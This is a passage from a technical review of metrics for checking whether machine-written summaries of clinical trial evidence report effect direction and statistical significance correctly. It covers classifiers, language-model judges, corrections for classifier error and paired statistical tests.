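| Findings compared | One main finding per summary | Every treatment-outcome pair |
| Complete disagreement (natural logarithms) | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Inversion of a significant effect | 0 | 0.83 for that pair |

The last row shows the main reason for using three labels. If the reference reports fewer hospital admissions with the tablet and the generated summary reports more, both report a significant difference, so findings-JSD scores them as agreeing.

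Delta-EI depends on more steps, each of which can fail. DeYoung and colleagues warn that tagging errors carry over into later steps, and that pairing every treatment with every outcome produces duplicates and pairs the review never discussed. Neither score has a label for insufficient evidence. In one review of vitamin B12 tablets, the authors wrote that the effect in patients with severe neurological symptoms had not been adequately documented. The classifier labelled this "no change", as if the review had found evidence of no effect.

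This may have happened often. The classifier chose "no change" for 57 per cent of the pairs it found in review abstracts, whereas the team's own annotators chose "no change" or "insufficient evidence" for a third of the reference summaries. The difference is large, though the two counts are not strictly comparable because the annotators labelled one finding per review.

### How well the scores match human ratings

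Findings-JSD did better than ROUGE in the test by Wallace and colleagues. A 0.1 rise in the score was associated with a 0.13-point fall in the doctor's five-point rating of factual accuracy. The relationship was statistically significant (p < 0.01) but very weak, with Findings-JSD explaining 5 per cent of the variance in the ratings.

Findings-JSD was too weak to show which of two summarisers was better, even though errors on single summaries partly average out in such a comparison. The doctor's ratings averaged 2.92 for the version of BART with extra training on trial reports and 3.46 for the version that also had key passages marked, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.001). The two versions' Findings-JSD scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.40).

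Delta-EI had its main test two years after its publication, when Wang and colleagues compared it and other automatic scores with their annotators' answers on about 600 summaries. They calculated correlations, which run from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The correlation with agreement on effect direction was 0.007 for ROUGE, 0.036 for BERTScore and -0.060 for Delta-EI. A negative correlation is expected for Delta-EI, since lower scores are better, but this one is close to zero. Unreliable human labels are unlikely to explain these results, because the annotators agreed well with each other about direction.

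The scores also ranked whole systems differently from people. In this table, 1 is best.

| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | Delta-EI | Direction, judged by people | People's overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

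ROUGE and Delta-EI both ranked ITTC-2 first, but human raters ranked it last for direction. Each score's rank correlation with the human ranking for direction is about -0.26. Six systems are too few to show that the true correlation is negative, but a good score would have produced a clearly positive one. Delta-EI's ranking was also unstable, with the baseline last on the reviews that people had rated but first of these six systems on the contest's full test set.

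Wang and colleagues still saw some promise in Delta-EI because its values tended to be a little lower where the directions agreed. They had more success with a simpler score they devised, PIO-Overlap, which counts how many of the patients, treatments and outcomes named in the reference also appear in the generated summary. It had a correlation of 0.358 with annotators' judgements of that overlap, but only 0.033 with agreement on direction. It can therefore show whether a summary addresses the right question, but not whether it gives the correct answer.

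### The classifier on review conclusions

Part of the trouble may be that these classifiers were trained on trial reports and then applied to the conclusions of reviews. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) tested one of them, the classifier in RobotReviewer, a program that extracts information from trial reports. They used it to label human-written Cochrane summaries as reporting a significant effect or not, then compared each label with the review's own meta-analysis, counting p < 0.05 as significant.

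The labels matched 68.6 per cent of the time, with a macro-F1 of 0.577. A program that always answered "not significant" would have been equally accurate, because 31.4 per cent of the reviews in the development set had a significant result. But that program's macro-F1 would have been about 0.41, so RobotReviewer's classifier does extract some information from the text.

A review of ibuprofen for children with migraine shows two causes of mismatch. One trial's abstract reported that ibuprofen was twice as likely as acetaminophen (paracetamol) to stop a migraine within two hours, but the classifier labelled it "no significant difference". This looks like a simple misreading. The review's meta-analysis also found a significant effect, but its authors wrote only that ibuprofen "appears to" improve freedom from pain, based on "low quality evidence" from two small trials. The classifier again chose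 "no significant difference". This mismatch is harder to attribute to a classifier error, because the authors had good reason to sound less confident than the p-value alone would suggest.

The 68.6 per cent therefore reflects both the classifier's errors and the reviewers' legitimate caution. It also depends on writing style. GPT-4's conclusions got a slightly higher macro-F1 than the human ones (0.628), and the team suggests this may be because GPT-4's opened with strong, direct statements about whether the treatment worked. A program like this may give a summariser a higher score for leaving out hedges that a correct conclusion needs.

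### A stronger classifier

Programs have become much more accurate at reading single trials. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on part of the Evidence Inference data. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.925, compared with 0.780 for the 2020 classifier. Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose model nearly eight times as large, scored 0.867 without training on the task. Li registered the success criteria before the test.

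The comparison with 2020 is not controlled, because the two classifiers used different parts of the articles. The correct answers have also been public since 2019, so the underlying model may have been trained on some of them. But when Li removed the article and left only the prompt, the macro-F1 fell to 0.438, so the model does depend on the article.

The new model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 90 per cent are right about 90 per cent of the time. Its average calibration error was 1.7 percentage points. Over the whole test set, 7.3 per cent of its answers were wrong, compared with 2.6 per cent of the answers in the 80 per cent with the highest probabilities. A reviewer could accept that 80 per cent and check the rest by hand.

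Its weakness is in judging the direction of an effect. If a drug lowers pain compared with a placebo, then the placebo raises pain compared with the drug, so swapping the two in the prompt should turn every "decrease" into an "increase". The model reversed only 67 per cent of its answers. In the remaining third, it seems to have identified the direction of the result without properly linking it to the comparison in the prompt. Li also tested it only on trial articles, and the hedged prose of a review may be harder.

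*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) uses the same data to build a stricter test. It pairs a true claim, such as that vitamin A significantly increases iron in the blood compared with placebo, with a copy that reverses only the direction of the effect, so a checker cannot tell the two apart by style. A finding of no significant difference has no clear opposite, so the dataset labels claims about such findings "uncertain". The study also found that the strength of clinical evidence can be recovered from language models' internal representations but not from the grades the models state. Asking a model how certain the evidence is may therefore be a poor way to check whether a summary has lost uncertainty.

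### Language models as judges

Many researchers now give the whole comparison to a large language model, which reads the texts and a scoring guide and returns a rating. *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this idea. Three language models wrote plain-language summaries of 115 trial abstracts, and two senior medical students rated how accurately the summaries reported individual findings. The team compared the students' ratings with several automatic scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the summaries in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

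| Automatic check | How it works | Tau with human ratings of findings |
|---|---|---|
| DAE | An entailment model predicts whether the source supports each small grammatical unit of the summary | 0.075 |
| QAFactEval | A program generates questions and compares the answers from both texts | 0.248 |
| Llama-2 | Language model as judge | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | Language model as judge | 0.405 |

GPT-4 was clearly the best of these four but still far from reliable. The standard was also uncertain, because the two students agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.47). The entailment model did badly even though judging whether one text follows from another is close to the real question. It was trained on general text, and splitting a sentence into small units may lose the comparison that gives a trial result its meaning.

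Ha and colleagues used stronger judges for *MedMeta*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen3 235B each compared a generated conclusion with the reference and scored it from 0 to 5, and the team averaged the three scores. To validate this panel, the team had nine people score conclusions for 20 meta-analyses, with three people rating each conclusion. The nine were three pharmacists, two biologists and four people with a master's degree in biohealth, and most had about two years' experience.

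| Conclusions written by | Correlation (r) | Average difference (people minus panel) | Range expected to hold 95% of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, from study abstracts | 0.74 | 0.14 | -1.18 to 1.46 |
| Gemma, from study abstracts | 0.65 | 0.31 | -1.42 to 2.04 |
| MedGemma, from memory | 0.81 | 0.27 | -1.08 to 1.62 |
| Gemma, from memory | 0.70 | 0.10 | -1.58 to 1.78 |

The paper's headline figure, 0.81, is the highest of the four, but it comes from conclusions that the model wrote without seeing any studies. A summariser works from studies, as the model did in the first two rows. With only 20 conclusions, the 95% interval around 0.81 runs from about 0.57 to 0.92, so the differences between the rows may be due to chance.

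On average, the panel scored conclusions almost as high as the people did, but its score for a single conclusion could be off by 1.5 points or more. That matters because one point separates a conclusion with the right main findings but missing details, which gets 3, from one that misrepresents the core message, which gets 2. The scoring guide also combines the main finding, numbers, caveats, safety and implications in one score, so a middling score does not show which of them was wrong.

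The panel was good at spotting gross errors. Conclusions from the reversed abstracts scored about 1 on average, while those from the true abstracts averaged between 2.5 and 3.2. This is an advance on BERTScore, which could not distinguish the two sets.

O4-mini was both a judge and one of the models evaluated, and smaller models from the other two judges' families were evaluated too. This may have biased the judges' scores, but people scored only conclusions by Gemma and MedGemma, so the validation cannot show whether o4-mini favoured its own conclusions.

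*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of language models as judges of medical text. These models may be biased towards the first of two answers, a longer answer, fluent but weak reasoning, or text from a related model. Researchers can reduce these biases by swapping the order of the answers, hiding which model wrote them, controlling their length and averaging over repeated runs or several judges. The models' agreement with experts was often moderate to strong, but it varied widely between tasks. Very few of the studies dealt with evidence synthesis, so most of this agreement was measured on other kinds of text, such as clinical notes and answers to patients' questions.

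Agreement also varies between criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Williams and colleagues that compared five judges with clinicians. Even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of the eleven criteria, and combining the judges into a jury helped little. *AI Consilium* recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion. For clinical trial summaries, that would mean testing direction, strength of claim and patient group separately, which *MedMeta* did not do.

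### Checking one claim at a time

Another remedy is to ask the judge a narrower question. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) had a jury of ten language models decide whether particular facts were present in clinical summaries. The jury's agreement with the majority verdict of seven doctors, measured by kappa, was 0.81 for summaries from one system and 0.75 for those from another. A single doctor reached 0.67 on the first set, although the intervals overlap widely. Unlike the jury in the comparison by Williams and colleagues, this one agreed with the doctors much better than any of its members did alone. The task may explain the difference, since it is easier to decide whether a fact is present than to judge the quality of a medical opinion.

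Claim-by-claim checks extend this to a whole text. *MedProbeBench* (2026), a test of machine-written medical guidelines, illustrates the steps:

1. Split the text into small claims that someone could verify individually.
2. Match each one to a list of claims from the reference, merging repeats so that a text gains nothing by repeating itself.
3. Check whether the cited sources support each claim.

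This resembles the rating form with a separate entry for each claim, and the labels can be more detailed than those in Delta-EI. The checker in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) labels each claim "supported", "refuted", "no evidence" or "ambiguous". "No evidence" here means that the retrieved passages do not settle the claim, whereas a reviewer's verdict of insufficient evidence is a finding about all the trials. A summary that reports that verdict accurately should therefore count as supported.

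Checkers of this kind can err when they read only the abstract. *Med-V1* (2026) uses small models to test whether an article's abstract supports the claim that cites it. When two annotators reviewed 100 of the guideline claims it had flagged, they had to allow for claims supported only in the full article. Abstracts often lack the needed evidence, and in the newer part of the Evidence Inference data, doctors could answer fewer than half of the prompts from the abstract alone.

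Several articles about one trial cause the opposite error. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that language models overweight repeated evidence from the same trial. If the first tablet trial had produced two articles, a checker might treat them as independent confirmation, even though the second article added no patients. One of the study's prompts includes an instruction to group the passages by trial before judging the claim.

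Experts do not always agree on the right answer to such a check. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five clinical experts judged each medical claim, taken from people's posts, against ten trial abstracts. In the final round, their agreement on individual abstracts was only 0.155, where 1 would be perfect. The doctors who labelled the Evidence Inference data agreed far more, at 0.784, though this may be a different measure. Their prompt specified the treatment, the comparison and the outcome, whereas a claim in a post may match no trial exactly, so each expert has to decide how close a match must be.

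For claims like these, a program's agreement with one expert is weak evidence that the program is right. Researchers have also used significance classifiers to compare how often large sets of generated and human summaries report a significant effect. This use is less demanding because errors on single summaries matter less, provided that the classifier errs in the same way on both sets.

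## Do generated summaries report significant results as often as human ones?

The share of significant results is the fraction of a set of summaries that report a significant effect. If this share is much higher for a summariser than for human authors on the same reviews, the summariser is probably overstating the evidence. If it is much lower, the summariser is probably missing real effects. A classifier can estimate the share for hundreds of texts with little effort. But a summariser can match the human share while getting most of the individual findings wrong, and classifier errors can make the two shares look different when they are the same.

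### Three fractions that are easy to confuse

The share of significant results is the percentage of summaries that report a significant effect, across a set of reviews with one summary each.

A summariser can also write many summaries of a single review, for instance with the trials in a different order each time. The fraction of those summaries that report a significant effect is specific to that review. If it is 0 or 1, the summaries all agree on whether the effect is significant, and if it is 0.5, they are evenly split.

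Agreement with the meta-analysis is the fraction of reviews in which the summary's verdict matches the pooled result. Suppose that 35 of 100 reviews have a significant meta-analysis, and compare three invented summarisers:

| Summariser | Share over the 100 reviews | Fraction over repeated outputs for one review | Agreement with the meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports an effect in the 35 right reviews | 35% | 0 or 1 | 100% |
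| Reports an effect in 35 wrong reviews | 35% | 0 or 1 | 30% |
| Ignores the trials and reports an effect at random, 35% of the time | About 35% | About 0.35 | About 55% |

All three summarisers report significant results in the same share of reviews. Comparing repeated outputs identifies the random summariser, but doesn't distinguish the one that is always right from the one that is consistently wrong on 70 reviews.

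### Where the 31 per cent comes from

DeYoung and colleagues measured all three in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, using about 2,600 Cochrane reviews of 16,500 trials. They used the RobotReviewer classifier to label each text by whether it reported a significant effect. To get repeated outputs, they shuffled the trials in each review 100 times and generated a new conclusion each time. In a separate experiment, they generated five different drafts from the same input with each summariser. To measure agreement, they compared the classifier's label with the review's meta-analysis.

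The published paper gives the share of significant results as 31.9 per cent in the training set, 31.4 per cent in the development set and 35.0 per cent in the test set. These figures count meta-analyses, not what the human authors wrote, although the paper describes them as the fraction of reviews "reporting a significant effect". An appendix to the first version, which DeYoung and colleagues released in January 2023, lists 113 significant and 247 non-significant results in the development set, and 113 out of 360 is 31.4 per cent.

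The same appendix gives the figures needed to calculate the share for the human conclusions. The classifier's recall for significant results was 0.283, so it labelled as "significant" 32 of the 113 conclusions that accompanied a significant meta-analysis. Its precision was 0.500, so it also gave that label to 32 of the other 247. In total, it labelled 64 of the 360 human conclusions "significant", or 18 per cent.

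A summariser's share should be compared with this 18 per cent, because the same classifier produced both figures. The 31.4 per cent is based on p-values, not labels on texts. The gap between the two human figures again reflects both classifier mistakes and the reviewers' caution. Each review also gets only one label, even if it pooled several outcomes.

The development set is unusual too, because the team kept only reviews whose trials fitted into 4,000 tokens. Its reviews therefore average 3.4 trials each, compared with 6.7 in the test set, and authors summarising so few trials may hedge more than usual.

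### GPT-4, the reviewers and a program that never changes its answer

The main comparison covers 14 summarisers. GPT-4 was prompted with one example, while the others were trained on the task. Pegasus is a model designed for summarisation, T5-Small is a small general-purpose text model, and PlanSum is a system for summarising opinions, built on an older type of neural network called an LSTM. The last row shows a program that always answers "not significant".

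| Conclusions written by | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.628 | 0.640 |
| Review authors | 0.577 | 0.686 |
| Pegasus | 0.568 | 0.714 |
| T5-Small | 0.540 | 0.600 |
| PlanSum | 0.414 | 0.683 |
| Always "not significant" | 0.407 | 0.686 |

The constant program is right about all 247 non-significant results. Its F1 is 0.814 for "not significant" and zero for "significant", which average 0.407.

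The human conclusions also matched in 247 cases, 32 significant and 215 not significant. Accuracy therefore cannot distinguish experts who read the trials from a constant program that reads nothing. By this measure Pegasus beats the experts and GPT-4 does worse than the constant program, but neither result is strong evidence of who is better at weighing evidence.

The human conclusions score higher on macro-F1 than the constant program, but not far above chance. A program that ignored the trials and answered "significant" for a random 31.4 per cent of reviews would score about 0.50, compared with 0.577 for the human conclusions and 0.490 for LED, one of the trained models.

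DeYoung and colleagues conclude that people generally did better than the summarisers, except GPT-4. They think GPT-4's score may be explained by its direct, formulaic openings, which their prompt encouraged by telling it to start with the conclusions and leave the detailed analysis for later. If so, part of GPT-4's lead over the reviewers reflects how easy its prose is to classify.

The lead is also uncertain because GPT-4's score probably comes from fewer reviews. An accuracy of 0.640 is impossible with 360 reviews, since 230 correct answers would give 0.639 and 231 would give 0.642. It matches 64 correct answers out of 100, and the team used 100 reviews for GPT-4 in the reordering experiment to save money. The 95% interval for that score runs from about 54 to 73 per cent, which includes the human figure.

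### Working back to the shares

The paper does not print the share of significant results for each summariser, but the two scores are enough to recover it. Let R be the number of correct labels, W the number of wrong ones, and a the number of significant results among the correct labels. Then

macro-F1 = ½ × [2a / (2a + W) + 2(R − a) / (2(R − a) + W)]

For Pegasus, an accuracy of 0.714 means that R is 257 and W is 103, and the macro-F1 is 0.568 only if a is 24. Pegasus therefore missed 89 of the 113 significant results. In its other 14 errors, it reported an effect that the meta-analysis did not support.

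In the next table, "overstated" means that the classifier found a significant effect in the text when the meta-analysis had none, and "understated" means the reverse.

| Conclusions written by | Labelled significant | Correct | Overstated | Understated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review authors | 64 of 360 (17.8%) | 32 | 32 | 81 |
| Pegasus | 38 of 360 (10.6%) | 24 | 14 | 89 |
| T5-Small | 117 of 360 (32.5%) | 43 | 74 | 70 |
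| PlanSum | 3 of 360 (0.8%) | 1 | 2 | 112 |
| GPT-4, per 100 reviews | About 51 | 23 | About 28 | About 8 |

PlanSum is almost the same as the constant program. T5-Small has the most misleading share, because its 32.5 per cent is very close to the 31.4 per cent of meta-analyses that were significant. Of the 117 reviews it reported as significant, 43 were, and choosing 117 at random would have found about 37. The shares for the ten other trained models range from 9 to 49 per cent.

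GPT-4's row assumes that 31 of its 100 reviews had a significant meta-analysis. If the true number was 25, the share of its conclusions reporting a significant effect was 57 per cent, and if it was 40, the share was 42 per cent. (The equation has a second solution, but it requires at least 41 significant reviews, which is unlikely.) Across that range, the classifier found significant effects in GPT-4's conclusions more than twice as often as in the human ones. GPT-4 missed a far smaller share of significant results than the reviewers did, about 8 of 31 compared with 81 of 113. But it overstated a larger share of non-significant results, about 28 of 69 compared with 32 of 247.

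That trade-off raises macro-F1, but a doctor might not want it. We can't yet conclude from these counts that GPT-4 is three times as prone to overstatement, because they all depend on a weak classifier that may label GPT-4's prose differently from a reviewer's.

### Five drafts of the same conclusion

DeYoung and colleagues also plotted histograms of the fraction of each summariser's five drafts per review that reported a significant effect. They found that the drafts were "biased towards no effect".

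Some of that lean is expected, because more than two thirds of the meta-analyses were not significant and even a perfect summariser would have most of its reviews at zero. Such a histogram can show a harmful bias only if it separates reviews with a significant meta-analysis from those without one.

Two examples in the paper's first version show what such a fraction can hide. One concerns ketanserin, a drug for Raynaud's phenomenon, in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow and cut off circulation. Two drafts called the drug "neither effective nor safe", while another reported that this kind of drug reduces ulcers in patients with scleroderma. Only the draft about ulcers was labelled "significant", matching the meta-analysis. The fraction was therefore 0.2, even though the summariser was able to write the right finding.

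The other example concerns antibiotic ointments for surgical wounds. The classifier labelled two of the five drafts "significant", a fraction of 0.4, yet all five favour the ointments. One of the three labelled "no significant difference" begins with the statement that a single application reduces the risk of infection. A human reader would probably have labelled all five "significant", a fraction of 1. Some of the apparent bias towards no effect may therefore come from the classifier.

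Five drafts also give less information than five separate attempts would, because in both examples some drafts are word-for-word copies of others with the last sentence missing.

### Nearly equal shares in *MS²*

Human labels do not solve the problem of equal shares. In the *MS²* study by DeYoung and colleagues, annotators labelled the direction of effect in 133 generated summaries and their references. Merging every label except "increases" gives a table with four cells:

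| | Reference: increases | Reference: anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated: increases | 56 | 23 | 79 |
| Generated: anything else | 26 | 28 | 54 |
| Total | 82 | 51 | 133 |

The summariser reported an increase in 59 per cent of cases and the review authors in 62 per cent. These totals make the summariser look well calibrated only because its errors nearly cancelled out. In 26 cases it did not report an increase that the review authors had reported, and in 23 it reported one that they had not. These 49 disagreements affected more than a third of the summaries. Both reported an increase in 56 cases, compared with about 49 expected if the generated summaries were assigned to the reviews at random.

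### Correcting a share for classifier errors

Most shares come from a classifier, and its errors shift them. Two error rates determine by how much. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the classifier chooses "significant" for a text that does report a significant effect. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that it chooses "not significant" for a text that does not. If the true share is θ, the observed share p is

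p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

The first term is the significant findings that the classifier catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does for language models that act as judges, gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

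If a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8, an observed share of 0.35 corresponds to a true share of (0.35 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.375, and an observed share of 0.45 corresponds to (0.45 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.625. The observed gap of 10 percentage points between the two sets therefore reflects a true gap of 25 points.

The gap grows after correction because the classifier understates differences between sets of texts. It would label 20 per cent of texts as reporting a significant effect even if none did, and only 60 per cent if all did. A true difference of 100 points would therefore be measured as 40, so the correction multiplies every measured difference by 2.5.

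### When the correction fails

That stretching applies to random error too. The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is Youden's J, which is zero for a classifier that does no better than guessing. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends reporting J with every corrected estimate, because the estimate's variance grows with 1/J². He also cites a 2003 result by Greiner that the corrected figure can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one.

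Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which applies the correction to police reports of car crashes, points out that the interval has to widen to allow for this. Suppose that each of the two observed shares comes from 360 summaries, and that for each set researchers estimated sensitivity from 100 hand-labelled texts and specificity from another 100. The corrected shares then have these 95% intervals:

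| Observed share | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.18 to 0.57 |
| 0.45 | 0.625 | 0.41 to 0.84 |

If the two sets are independent, the interval for the 25-point difference runs from about −4 to 54 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

The formula can also give impossible answers, such as a true share of −0.125 when the share observed with this classifier is 0.15. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, set negative estimates to zero. That is sensible when the estimate is slightly below zero, but one far below zero suggests that the error rates are wrong.

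Rare errors such as inversions are hard to count automatically. According to *Counting the Uncounted*, when the true rate is about one in a thousand, a checker produces more false alarms than real cases unless its specificity is nearly perfect. If 10 of 1,000 summaries reversed an effect, a checker with a specificity of 0.95 would raise about 50 false alarms, and a small error in estimating that specificity would change that count by more than ten, the number of real cases.

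Low sensitivity also makes the corrected rate uncertain. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of AI agents and caught only about a fifth of the defects. If the model reported a defect in one case out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 29 to 56 per cent, and if it reported none, the correction could not recover the true rate at all. The study presents this range as an illustration, because it measured sensitivity on whole patterns of failure but the reported rate on single turns of a conversation. A similar mismatch would arise if a researcher used a classifier's sensitivity on trial reports to correct a share measured on review conclusions.

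### Different error rates for people and machines

The most likely problem in comparing human and generated summaries is that the classifier has different error rates on the two sets. Suppose that the true share is 40 per cent and specificity is 0.8 in both sets. Suppose also that sensitivity is 0.8 for GPT-4's direct sentences, which are easy to label, but only 0.5 for the reviewers' hedged paragraphs.

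| | GPT-4 | Review authors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Observed share | 44% | 32% | 12 points |
| Corrected with a sensitivity of 0.6 for both | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Corrected with each set's own sensitivity | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Correcting both sets with the same error rates makes a false difference two and a half times larger. Fiedler found that this can happen in practice when he had language models judge exam answers written by two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In at least one comparison, using shared error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

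*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It shows that the corrected estimate stays unbiased on new data, under an assumption it calls mild and realistic. According to Fiedler, the assumption is that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, not on which model wrote it. That may hold for short answers with a clear solution, but it is hard to defend for a comparison between GPT-4's formulaic openings and Cochrane's careful hedging.

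The Cochrane study's figures for human conclusions cannot fill this gap. Its recall of 0.283 and its 0.870 for non-significant results can't be used as sensitivity and specificity, because both compare the label with the meta-analysis instead of with what the text states. A reviewer's caution therefore counts as a classifier error. Correcting GPT-4's share of about 51 per cent with these figures would give well over 200 per cent.

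To get usable rates, people would have to read a sample from each set and record whether each text reports a significant effect. The samples have to be random, because a validation set chosen for convenience can misstate the correction if the classifier makes more errors on some kinds of item than others (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, 2026).

Once those labels exist, there is a sturdier way to use them. Fiedler found that a method called PPI++ held up better than Rogan-Gladen when the judge was poor:

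estimate = human-labelled share + λ × (classifier's share on the other texts − classifier's share on the human-labelled texts)

Suppose readers find a significant effect in 40 of 100 sampled summaries, and the classifier finds one in 30 per cent of those same 100 and 34 per cent of the rest. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 40 + 0.5 × (34 − 30), or 42 per cent. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the classifier were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction would instead divide by a number near zero.

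### A fair comparison

A fair comparison uses the same reviews for both kinds of summary and keeps the pairs together, as in the four-cell table for *MS²*. McNemar's test then checks whether the two shares differ. It ignores the pairs that agree and asks whether the switches are lopsided. With b switches in one direction and c in the other,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

or, for small numbers, the probability of a split at least that uneven if each switch were a coin toss. For *MS²*, b is 23 and c is 26, and the coin-toss version gives p = 0.78. The generated share is 2.3 points below the reference share, with a 95% interval from 12.6 points below to 8.1 points above.

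A high p-value here shows only that the test found no difference between the totals. It would be 0.78 whether the 49 switches occurred among 133 reviews or 10,000. A report therefore needs to give the number of switches next to the test result.

The same test can compare accuracy, with b and c counting the reviews in which only one of the two summaries matched the meta-analysis. Pegasus matched ten more meta-analyses than the reviewers did. DeYoung and colleagues did not publish the paired results, but the counts recovered above limit how much the two sets of matches can overlap. With the most overlap, Pegasus alone matched in 18 reviews and the reviewers alone in 8, which gives p = 0.08. With the least, the numbers are 56 and 46 and p is about 0.37, so Pegasus's lead is not significant under any possible overlap.

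Overstatements and understatements need separate counts, each with its own denominator, because a doctor may worry more about giving useless treatments than about overlooking useful ones, or the reverse. In *MS²*, the summariser reported an increase in 23 of the 51 cases where the reference did not (45 per cent, with an interval from 32 to 59). It failed to report one in 26 of the 82 cases where the reference did (32 per cent, from 23 to 42). Those 26 include the eight summaries with no usable finding, which some researchers would prefer to count separately.

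If a classifier supplies the labels, the intervals must also account for the uncertainty in its error rates. Researchers can do this with a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole papers because several comparisons came from each one. The equivalent for summaries is to resample whole reviews, keeping each human conclusion with all of its generated drafts, because drafts from the same trials are not independent.

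Studies of this kind also need to be larger than most have been. If the generated and human summaries disagree about significance in 37 per cent of pairs, as in *MS²*, a study needs about 1,160 reviews to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference in how often they report significant results, even if every label is correct. That is more than three times the size of the Cochrane development set.

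## Why do trained summarisers write the wrong conclusion?

Researchers have counted these errors more thoroughly than they have explained them. Some proposed causes follow directly from how developers build and train summarisers, a few more have experimental support, and the rest are educated guesses.

### Training rewards likely words

To fine-tune a summariser, developers give it the trial reports and adjust its parameters until it assigns the reference summary as high a probability as possible. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung and colleagues write the standard objective as a sum over the tokens of the reference:

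Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the text of the trials and yₜ is the token at position t. At each step the model predicts the next token from the trials and the reference's preceding words. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a token given a probability of 0.3 adds 1.2 nats and one given a probability of 1 adds nothing.

The training loss weights every token equally, although the finding may depend on a single "not". Suppose a conclusion has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, for a total loss of about 120 nats. In the study's training set, 31.9 per cent of the meta-analyses were significant. A model that learned only this proportion and ignored the trials would have an average loss of 0.63 nats on the word that decides the finding. Reading the trials perfectly would remove that loss, but this would reduce the total by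 only about half of one per cent. Imitating Cochrane's style slightly better, so that the probability of every token rose from 0.300 to 0.302, would reduce the total by a little more.

In a real conclusion, the finding affects several words and so accounts for more of the training loss, but most of the text is still background, caveats and calls for research. The next step, choosing which version of the model to keep, has the same weakness. DeYoung and colleagues kept the version of each summariser with the best ROUGE-1 score on held-out reviews, and a missing "not" barely changes a ROUGE score.

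The arithmetic is certain, but nobody has shown how many wrong conclusions it explains. Showing that would require comparing two summarisers that differ only in whether training gives extra weight to the finding. The study does include two versions of one system, REFLECT. The version trained with the standard objective had a macro-F1 of 0.532, and the version trained with reinforcement learning, which scores whole summaries, had 0.505, so changing the training method does not by itself fix the problem. DeYoung and colleagues also observe that summarisers often fail to choose the best conclusion even when it is among their top candidates. We would expect this if training had barely distinguished a right conclusion from a wrong one in the same style.

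### Text that did not fit

Early summarisers also missed much of the evidence. The version of BART that Wallace and colleagues used could take in only 1,024 tokens, or about 100 per trial in an average review, including the title. Each trial's text averaged 475 tokens in the similar Cochrane data that DeYoung and colleagues used later, so only about a fifth of it would have fitted.

Wallace and colleagues put the titles into the model's input first. They then cycled through the abstracts in random order, adding sentences alternately from the beginnings and the ends until they reached the length limit. An abstract usually opens with background and closes with the trial's conclusion. The results, including patient numbers and confidence intervals, come in between, so they were the most likely part to be left out.

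One of the five versions of BART filled its input first with the abstracts of large trials that a program had judged to be at low risk of bias. Its average rating for factual accuracy was 3.33 out of 5, compared with 2.92 for the version with the same training but the usual selection (p ≈ 0.01). This is decent evidence that the choice of text affects the conclusion, though the new method also changed the order of the trials.

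However, truncation cannot be the main cause, because the errors continued without it. DeYoung and colleagues' summarisers could all process the short reviews in the development set in full, and the trained models still had macro-F1 scores between 0.41 and 0.57.

Current language models accept far longer texts, but they do not use every part equally well. Polzak and colleagues found that most of their 24 models tended to become less accurate as the input grew. Length may not be the only cause, since longer inputs often include more trials, which creates more room for disagreement. When the articles exceeded a model's limit, the team fed them in piece by piece and had the model revise its answer after each piece. This method cuts no text, but the model never processes all the trials at once.

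### Abstracts without the numbers

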